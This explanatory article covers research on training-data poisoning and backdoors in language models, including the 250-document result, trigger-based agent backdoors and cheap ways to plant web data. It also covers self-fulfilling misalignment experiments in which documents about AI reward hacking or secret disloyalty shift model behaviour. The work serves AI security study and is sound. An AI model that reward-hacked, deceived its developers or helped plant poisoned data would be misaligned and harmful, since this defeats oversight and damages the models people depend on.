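# Can a small share of harmful training text change how an AI model behaves?

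## How training text shapes a model, and what counts as a small share

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. It learns to do this from a huge collection of writing, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some of that writing is false, abusive or of poor quality, and some may have been put there to tamper with models that would later train on it. Researchers have tested how much this matters by adding measured amounts of harmful text to training data and comparing the resulting models with models trained without it. Their findings can look contradictory, partly because people mean different things by "copying" and by "a small amount".

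### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. In training, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a penalty of 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in a direction that would have made the penalty slightly smaller. Each adjustment is based on a batch of passages and counts as one training step. A full run takes many thousands of steps.

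The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true or decent. An encyclopedia entry and a racist rant both lead to the same kind of adjustment, which makes their words more probable after the words that preceded them. Because the model learns which text follows which, a rant on an extremist forum raises the probability of rants mainly in text that looks like an extremist forum. Only experiments can determine how far the effect reaches beyond such text.

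### From web text to an assistant

Developers train models in stages, and few publish the details. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and intermediate versions of the model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. In this stage, Olmo 3 was trained only to predict the next token, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls. Midtraining kept the same objective but used 100 billion tokens of selected material with more code, mathematics and questions with answers. The team also deliberately mixed in instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the models for long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may follow a question with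 five more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token in example conversations with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the software raises the probability of those that earn a reward, such as a correct answer to a sum. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text. "Fine-tuning" can also mean any further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset, which experimenters often use because it takes little compute.

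The boundaries between training stages are loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* covers another open model whose middle phases used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 8 trillion for pretraining. That is a far larger share of the total than in Olmo 3. Two experiments that both add harmful text "in midtraining" may therefore be rather different.

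### Planted text, triggers and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. Attackers usually poison a language model with poisoned documents, which are texts planted in the training data to change how the model behaves. Often the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular string or situation, called the trigger. Behaviour that depends on a trigger in this way is called a backdoor.

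In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted training documents that each open with ordinary prose, continue with a trigger string and end in gibberish. A model that has learned this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then writes gibberish. Researchers commonly score such attacks by their attack success rate, the percentage of tests with the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears. They also check that the behaviour does not appear without the trigger, because an attacker wants the model to seem normal when its owner tests it on ordinary questions.

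Security researchers worried about poisoning long before modern chatbots existed. The first known attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed that about 100 emails in a training set of 10,000 could ruin a popular spam filter if each contained an entire English dictionary. After training on those emails as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam, so it marked legitimate mail as spam too.

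The image backdoors of 2017 were much harder for users to spot than a broken filter. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of US street signs that read a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 pictures to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000. The trained system then identified faces carrying the attackers' pattern as a person the attackers had chosen in over 90% of tests.

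Attacks like these require access to the training process. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could gain that access through web data for very little money. Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one controls which images later users download from it. The researchers could have poisoned 0.01% of the collection for $60. Wikipedia's bulk snapshots copy its pages in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit a page just before it is copied. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after a moderator removes it from the site.

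Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper. The famous real case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which appeared on Twitter in 2016 and learned from its conversations with users instead. Users sent it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017).

### What "the AI copied it" can mean

"Copying" is too vague a term to test in a present-day language model, though it seems to describe Tay, which took in abuse and repeated it. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of abusive forum posts, and someone reports that the model has copied them. This could mean that the model can write such a post when a user asks for one. It could mean that the model is abusive by default, insulting even a user who asks about train times. It could mean that the model insults people only in response to a trigger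 and is otherwise civil. Or it could mean that the model has learned to tell abusive posts from civil ones, which would be useful to the forum's moderators.

These claims are separate and need separate tests. A researcher can test behaviour on request by asking the model for it. Default behaviour shows only in answers to ordinary questions, which must be compared with the answers of a model that did not train on the posts. To test for a backdoor, the researcher runs prompts with and without the trigger. To test recognition, the researcher has the model sort posts whose labels are already known.

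Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. Training a model to predict the next token almost guarantees that it gains some ability to produce abuse on request, because the correct prediction in the middle of an abusive thread is more abuse. The same training teaches it to recognise abuse, since a model that could not tell an abusive thread from a civil one would predict both badly. Extra exposure to such posts could therefore, in principle, make a model better at writing and spotting abuse without making its answers about train times any less polite. Backdoor experiments, however few documents they need, measure behaviour under a trigger rather than the change in default behaviour that most people fear.

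### Count and share

The amount of harmful text in a corpus can be given as a count, which is the absolute number of harmful documents or tokens, or as a share, which is their percentage of all the training text. Modern corpora are so large that a very small share can be a large count. The 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues planted were about 0.008% of their training set. The 0.01% of LAION-400M that $60 would have bought is a similar share, but it is about 40,000 pictures, or 800 times as many.

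A share also depends on the unit. In one run of the spam-filter experiment, the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, but each contained a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that together these emails held more than six times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. Anyone quoting the 2% figure for that attack should therefore specify that it is a share of messages.

The share also depends on which text the harmful documents are measured against. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of several sizes with 250 documents totaling about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of their largest model's pretraining text. The same documents would make up about 0.000007% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, 0.0004% of its midtraining text and 0.0009% of its post-training text. The largest of these Olmo 3 figures is about 130 times the smallest.

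Training corpora have also been growing faster than models. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues used roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, following an older rule for the best use of computing power. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, which is more than 800 per parameter.

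It therefore matters whether an effect depends on the number of harmful documents or their share of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text would have to get 5.9 billion tokens into it, or about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and the amount required would grow with the corpus. If a few hundred documents are enough regardless of corpus size, a larger corpus doesn't make the attack harder. It may make the attack easier, because a larger crawl takes in more places to plant the documents.

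### A counting example

A simplified calculation, which is not a finding about any real model, shows how a few hundred documents could matter among billions. Suppose a model gives each answer in proportion to how often that answer appeared in training in the same context, meaning the subject or wording that the answer has to follow. If that context has *b* planted documents and *c* clean ones, the model gives the planted answer with frequency *b* / (*b* + *c*).

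The assumption has some basis in the training rule. Suppose a context occurs *n* times in the corpus and the planted continuation follows it *k* times. If the model gives that continuation probability *p*, the total penalty is −*k* log *p* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*), with all other continuations grouped together. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *k*/*n*, so the penalty is smallest when the model's probability equals the fraction of times the continuation follows that context in the corpus.

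| Context | Planted documents | Clean documents | Planted answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular subject | 250 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% of the time |
| An obscure subject | 250 | 1,000 | 20% of the time |
| After a trigger that no clean text contains | 250 | 0 | 100% of the time |

The calculation does not use the size of the whole corpus. Adding another trillion tokens about cooking would leave every row unchanged, provided the new text never mentioned the subjects or the trigger. On this account, an attacker's influence depends on their share of the text in a given context, and a trigger lets them create a context that no other text shares. The attacker's 250 documents would therefore have little influence on a popular subject, where other documents far outnumber them, but they can still shape what the model does after the trigger.

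Real models differ from the sum in several ways. They generalise between contexts because the same parameters serve all of them. A model that sees a thousand clean pages on an obscure disease also learns from millions of clean pages on medicine, which ought to pull the 20% down, but planted text might equally affect the model's answers on neighbouring subjects where nobody planted anything. The sum also ignores the number of training steps. It implies that a single planted document with a unique trigger would work as well as 250, which cannot be right when each step changes the parameters only slightly. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour. Finally, the sum describes a base model at best. Post-training then pushes the model towards answers that may have been rare in the corpus, so a frequency in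 pretraining text may not carry over to an assistant's replies.

Researchers disagree about how much each of these factors matters, and their experiments have led to three views. The first is that a few hundred planted documents are enough to install a behaviour, however large the corpus around them. The second is that models take on the conduct their training text describes, so ordinary writing about how AI systems act can shape them without any trigger. The third is that exposure to bad text does not by itself determine how a model behaves, because the effect depends on the surrounding data and the later stages of training.

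## The view that a few hundred planted documents are enough

Security researchers have usually expressed the amount of training data an attacker would need to control as a percentage of the total. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text, which would be millions of documents in a corpus as large as Olmo 3's. By this measure, the biggest models are the safest because they are trained on the most text.

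Souly and colleagues doubted that an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model. They came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Larger models train on more clean text, which ought to dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, so the two effects might cancel out. The team's 2025 paper is the main evidence that larger models take no more documents to poison, at least for simple backdoors.

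### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training run. They trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

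The backdoor was the gibberish one described earlier, which security researchers call a denial-of-service attack because it makes a model useless on any text that contains the trigger. The team chose it partly because its effect is visible during pretraining. The effect of a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not be visible at that stage, since a base model will continue a harmful text with more of the same whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

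The team measured gibberish using perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token, calculated as in training. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100, which roughly means the model is choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the team compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged.

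The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked when the share was 22 times smaller. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for a given model also made little difference.

Anthropic's published plots help explain why 100 documents were too few. The 7 and 13 billion parameter models hardly react to the trigger until they have trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Perplexity after the trigger then climbs steeply, reaching 450 to 600 by 200 to 300 documents. A run with only 100 documents ended before the climb began. The figure of 250 is the middle of the three amounts the team chose to test, rather than an exact threshold, and in the larger models the effect began at about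 half that number. The smallest model was the slowest to learn, and with 250 documents its perplexity rose by only about 240.

In the 13 billion parameter model's training run, poisoned documents were on average about a billion clean tokens apart, compared with 48 million in the smallest model's standard run. The larger model evidently kept enough of what it learned from one poisoned document for the next to build on.

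### Why the count can matter more than the share

A simplified sum shows how this could happen. Suppose that each poisoned document pushes the model towards gibberish after the trigger by an amount *d*, and that each clean document pulls it back by an amount *e*. After *k* poisoned documents and *c* clean ones, the net push is *kd* − *ce*. If the attack works once the net push reaches some threshold *T*, the attacker needs

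*k* = (*T* + *ce*) / *d*

documents. If no clean text contains the trigger, as in the last row of the earlier counting example, *e* is close to zero and the attacker needs about *T*/*d* documents, however large *c* is. On a popular subject *e* is substantial, *ce* dwarfs *T*, and *k* has to grow in proportion to *c*, so the attacker needs a share.

The sum also suggests that a constant number of planted documents might not be enough in a large enough corpus. Clean text can still disturb a backdoor by accident, because the model uses the same parameters in every context. If *e* is tiny but not zero, *ce* will eventually matter. In the main runs the model and the corpus grew together, so a larger *d* in the larger models may have hidden a larger *ce*. The runs with half and double the text hold the model fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus size.

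In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik attempt a more formal explanation by exactly solving a much smaller problem, in which a single artificial neuron sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only add up its inputs, the poisoned points shift its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies α further in that direction, so the trigger pushes the neuron's output towards the wrong label by an amount proportional to πα². If the neuron can also learn a squared feature, the poisoned points create a trigger detector whose strength is proportional to πα². The detector responds to the square of the distance, so the push is proportional to πα⁴.

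The difference is large when the poisoned fraction is small. An attacker who cuts that fraction by a factor of 10,000 must make the trigger 100 times stronger for it to work on the purely linear neuron, but only 10 times stronger on the neuron that learns a feature.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it is a partial one at best. In their model, an attacker needs a stronger trigger when the share of planted text is smaller, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same and the attack still worked. The theory makes it less surprising that a network can learn a rare but distinctive signal, though it doesn't predict that the share will stop mattering altogether.

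### Switching languages in a half-trained model

A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to fluent German after the trigger. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had released intermediate versions from its training, so the team could resume pretraining from the halfway point with poisoned text mixed in, which takes far less computing power than starting again.

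The researchers trained models for 300 steps with poisoned shares ranging from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned passages switched to German about equally often, whatever the share. The researchers also took versions of Pythia from three points in its original training, the last of which had seen four times as much clean text as the first, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. After four batches, or more than 4,000 passages, all three had learned the backdoor well. That is too many passages to show how little poison is enough, but the result suggests that long clean training doesn't protect a model against poison that arrives later.

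Models needed more poisoned passages when these were packed densely into each batch. A batch in these experiments holds 1,024 passages, so a model gets through 1,024 poisoned passages in two steps if half of each batch is poison, and in ten steps if a tenth is. The result fits the team's idea that learning takes a certain number of successive steps, since adding a second hundred poisoned passages to a batch would then do little more than the first hundred did. If that is right, the number of steps that include poison is a better measure than the number of poisoned documents. For an outside attacker the two numbers are nearly the same, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized corpus will seldom land in the same batch.

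The team then stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases to compare, Souly and colleagues declined to propose a rule. In a separate test, they trained an almost finished model on five batches of pure poison. The attack success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In a logarithmic decline, each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before.

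Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Training on a little clean text stopped most of these mistaken switches, while the response to the real trigger persisted. This makes the backdoor harder to find by accident, so poison planted early in training may be harder to detect than poison planted late.

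### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so researchers can test across a much wider range of dataset sizes whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

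They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The team also fitted formulas to these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with *n* training examples of which *β* are poisoned, the fitted success rate is (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*β*. The success rate therefore stays the same as long as 0.9^*β* × log(*n*/2) does. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the logarithm from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five extra poisoned examples offset that increase, so the required number rises very slowly with the size of the dataset. The formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact numbers. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned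 examples, well below what the actual runs needed, and the team warns that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is during training, had a much larger effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outsider can't control this setting and usually doesn't know it, so even if the number needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, an attacker can't look it up in advance.

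Finally, Souly and colleagues tried to remove the German backdoor by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, longer fine-tuning brought it close to zero. But they designed this training to counter a backdoor they knew about. A developer who doesn't know that somebody has planted a switch to German has no reason to train against it.

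### Tests by other teams in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more complicated backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to work as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands. The poisoned examples trained it to take a harmful action alongside the requested one when the trigger was present. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it took hold in many runs. There was no steady trend when the runs were sorted by the share of poisoned examples instead of the number.

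This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the evidence is limited because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning tests. The result is also evidence against a single threshold for all cases. The agent needed roughly ten times as many poisoned examples as GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to switch languages, though the model and training settings differed as well as the behaviour. Results near the threshold also depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same mixture of data, differing only in their random seed, had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

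Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data helps the attacker in one way. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the harmful action on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. The other 20 had learned the harmful action but had not learned to limit it to prompts with the trigger, which makes a backdoor easy to catch.

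In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that adding clean data can create a backdoor that poisoned data alone does not. In their simplest case, they trained a small program to classify handwritten digits, using 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the program labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, it labelled 60.5% of them as 7.

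This happened because every 0 to 4 in the first training set had both a patch and the label 7, so the program could learn to predict the label from the shape of the digit. With the clean pictures added, only the patch predicted the label. Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In one experiment with a fixed training set of 30,000 examples, the attack success rate was zero when all the examples were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and zero again when all were poisoned.

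The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated clean data weakened it. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any given piece of poison, so these results don't imply that a bigger web crawl strengthens the poison in it. But they do show that neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data fully describes an attack, because clean text can dilute a backdoor, have no effect on it, or teach the model exactly when to use it, depending on its content.

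### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

Much of the public heard a more dramatic version of the 250-document result. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that a few hundred documents could poison "even the biggest AI models". TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* said that 250 corrupted files made advanced models "collapse instantly". The researchers' own publicity partly encouraged this reading. Davies and Gal, two of the paper's authors, wrote in a summary for an Oxford research group's website that 250 documents could produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic was more careful, and wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

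The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, and Pythia's scores on seven standard tests stayed within a percentage point of the clean model's. This normal behavior makes a backdoor hard to find, but it also shows that the models had not broadly deteriorated.

The experiments also did not include the biggest models. The largest one tested had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the larger Olmo 3 model, and trained on 260 billion tokens, compared with Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. Spread evenly through 5.9 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be almost 24 billion tokens apart. A model might retain enough from each document across that gap, particularly if large models learn more from each example, but this is an extrapolation.

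The behaviours were also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a backdoor that triggers gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model. Some evidence supports this objection. When Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, 2,500 pretraining documents produced the behaviour on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single run. The number of documents needed may stay constant as the corpus grows but still be much higher for the most dangerous behaviours.

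Every one of these attacks on language models used a trigger, and this is the most important point for the question of copying. Without a trigger, the share of harmful text does seem to matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments that corrupted a fraction *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured the model's general quality by its perplexity on clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law, *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. Under a law of that form, adding clean text to a fixed amount of poison reduces the harm.

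The main result is that 250 documents placed directly in the training text gave models of up to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor. This is a serious security finding, but it does not support the idea that a few hundred unpleasant web pages will make a model unpleasant.

### Getting the documents into a corpus

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to publish it somewhere and hope that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) picks it up and that the developer's filters let it through.

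The classic evidence that outsiders can get planted text into training data is the work of Carlini and colleagues on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. They estimated that a vandal with good timing could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in a snapshot. Souly and colleagues put this at about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, which is some 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest model's training text. Even if the 0.27% figure were a hundred times too high, it would still be about 17 times that share. However, these weaknesses belonged to particular datasets in 2023, and maintainers can fix them once they know of them. More recently, a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, also found that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

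In January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. The 250-document result is about planting a backdoor, which is different from general sabotage. If the corrupted pages share no trigger, the power law in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* is the better guide to the campaign's effect, and the campaign would have to supply a noticeable share of a corpus that runs to trillions of tokens.

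Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting poisoned text into the training data, and that the number of documents matters less. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page got in could make that page longer. This argument has some merit, but Anthropic's own results on densely packed poison suggest that one enormous page might have less effect than many short ones if the model trains on all of that page within a few steps.

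It is hard for outsiders to judge how much filters help, because few developers publish the details of their training data. An attacker with enough patience can make up for a filter by planting more documents. If the filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents, 2,500 must reach it for 250 to survive. If it removes 99%, 25,000 must reach it. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that a filter would need to catch almost every poisoned document. Pages that end in hundreds of random tokens should be among the easier ones to catch. But Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison written as sample conversations, and prose has far fewer signs that a filter could detect.

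The developer does have the advantage of acting after the attacker. Anthropic points out that attackers must choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. A developer looking for planted documents might well notice tens of thousands of pages that all pair the same odd string with the same odd behaviour, but a few hundred would be easier to miss.

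## The view that models take on the conduct their training text describes

The web contains a lot of writing in which AI systems lie, seize power or kill people, including science fiction, news reports and technical papers on how AI could go wrong. Hardly anyone wrote it to attack a model. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this writing will learn how AIs behave and then act the same way once a developer tells it that it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned if it doesn't act as its developers and users intend, for example if it deceives them or resists being switched off.

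Unlike a backdoor, this effect would change a model's default behaviour. It would also put people who write about the dangers of AI in an awkward position, because their warnings would help cause the behaviour they describe.

### Acting on a statement from training

In the earlier counting example, a document affected only what a model wrote in the same context. Self-fulfilling misalignment requires text to affect behavior in unrelated contexts. For example, a review of a film about a murderous computer would have to influence how a model responds to a user who wants help with a spreadsheet. The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model is trained on a statement and later acts on it in a conversation where the statement does not appear.

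Suppose thousands of training articles say that Claude cheats on tests whenever it can, but none shows how. A user later addresses the model as Claude and gives it a programming exercise, along with the code that will mark the answer. Because of a flaw in that code, an answer that redefines the test function will always pass. The prompt doesn't mention Claude's habits, but the model has to predict what Claude would write next. It has learned from the articles to link the name to cheating, and from other text what cheating on a programming test looks like. Together, these make it more likely to write an answer that redefines the test function.

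A short calculation shows what this would mean for the amount of text. Suppose that a model, when told it is an AI assistant, plays a hostile character with probability *h* and a decent one otherwise. If hostile characters take some harmful action with frequency *a* and decent ones with frequency *b*, the model takes it with frequency

*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

With *a* at 90% and *b* at 5%, increasing *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the rate of the harmful action from 13.5% to 30.5%. Nobody has measured *h* in a real model, and a real model may not choose between characters so neatly. But if something like this happens, the rate would depend on how much of the text about AI systems describes hostile rather than decent AI, and text on other subjects would make no difference, as in the counting example. Adding stories about decent AI should then lower the rate.

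### Documents about cheating

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this mechanism in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, with an experiment much like the programming example. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of web-style documents, one describing a Claude that always exploits flaws in its scoring and the other describing a Claude that never does. Neither set included demonstrations of reward hacking, and both used words about it at similar rates. Any difference between the models trained on them should therefore come from the claims about Claude rather than from exposure to the topic.

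The team trained several base models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. In the largest model of an internal series, the pro-cheating documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the anti-cheating documents lowered it to 3.5%. In a Claude Haiku base model, the pro-cheating documents raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the anti-cheating documents lowered it to 2.9%. The pro-cheating documents did not increase cheating in one other model, and the anti-cheating documents did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task anyway.

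The team also found a tiny effect on a programming test with flawed marking code. After a light round of training that taught only the answer format, the Haiku model trained on the pro-cheating documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model with no added documents. The model trained on the pro-cheating documents succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other models never did.

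More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or close to it under every method the team tried, and the extra deception disappeared under all but one. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some were too small to distinguish from chance. A further test suggests that a difference can remain after post-training without being visible. The team took models that showed almost no sign of reward-seeking after post-training and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them began to cheat more, but those previously trained on the pro-cheating documents reasoned about maximising their reward much more often than the others.

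The pro-cheating set held about 150 million tokens, roughly 360 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. Nathan Hu and colleagues trained the models on it three times at the very end of pretraining. They called the work preliminary and wrote that it did not point to an immediate safety concern, because they had made the claims about Claude artificially prominent.

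### From a block of documents to the whole web

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, extended the worry to ordinary training data in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He argued that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models' bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. He called for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small-scale comparisons of possible remedies, and finally a large-scale trial at an AI company. In the comments, he added that the existing evidence came from training on documents grouped in a block, and he wanted to know whether the effect would stay strong if developers spread such text through the pretraining data.

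Some readers objected that a sufficiently capable AI would work out deception for itself, even if developers removed every mention of it. Turner replied that they had misunderstood him. He was concerned that text about deceptive AI might make a model more inclined to deceive, whether or not it already knew that deception exists. Similarly, a model can be able to write abuse on request without being abusive by default. Turner also added a note to the essay telling AI pessimists to keep sharing their opinions, since developers can change what a model trains on without anyone censoring the public debate. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the theory is still "pretty hypothetical".

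The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and critics told the group that such stories could cause what they describe. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, accepts that the idea is sound in principle. But the group argues that the effect usually requires text that is extremely prominent in training, rather than part of the background, and little or no later training to counter it. As evidence, it points to the reward-hacking experiment, in which the effect dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour. That was a fair reading of the experiment, but the experiment could not show what hostile text would do when spread throughout pretraining.

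### Four models that differ in what they learned about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran something close to the experiment Turner had asked for. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The unfiltered model used this text unchanged. For the filtered model, the team replaced documents about AI with repeats of other documents. Two more models were "upsampled", meaning the team added extra text of one kind to their training data. These models used the unfiltered text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. In the "misalignment upsampled" model's extra documents, the AI takes the harmful option and the text explains why it rejected the safe one. In the "alignment upsampled" model's, the AI does the opposite.

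The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the harmful or disloyal action. The team averaged this rate over eight versions of each prompt, half of which listed the two actions in reverse order.

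Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 "Article" questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and 1,503 "Textbook" questions based on an introduction to AI safety. The team then had language models write roughly 2,800 extra documents of each kind to match each Article question. The models wrote none for the Textbook questions, so those questions show whether an effect extends to situations the documents did not cover. These are the rates before post-training.

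| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled (about 1%) | 51% | 40% |
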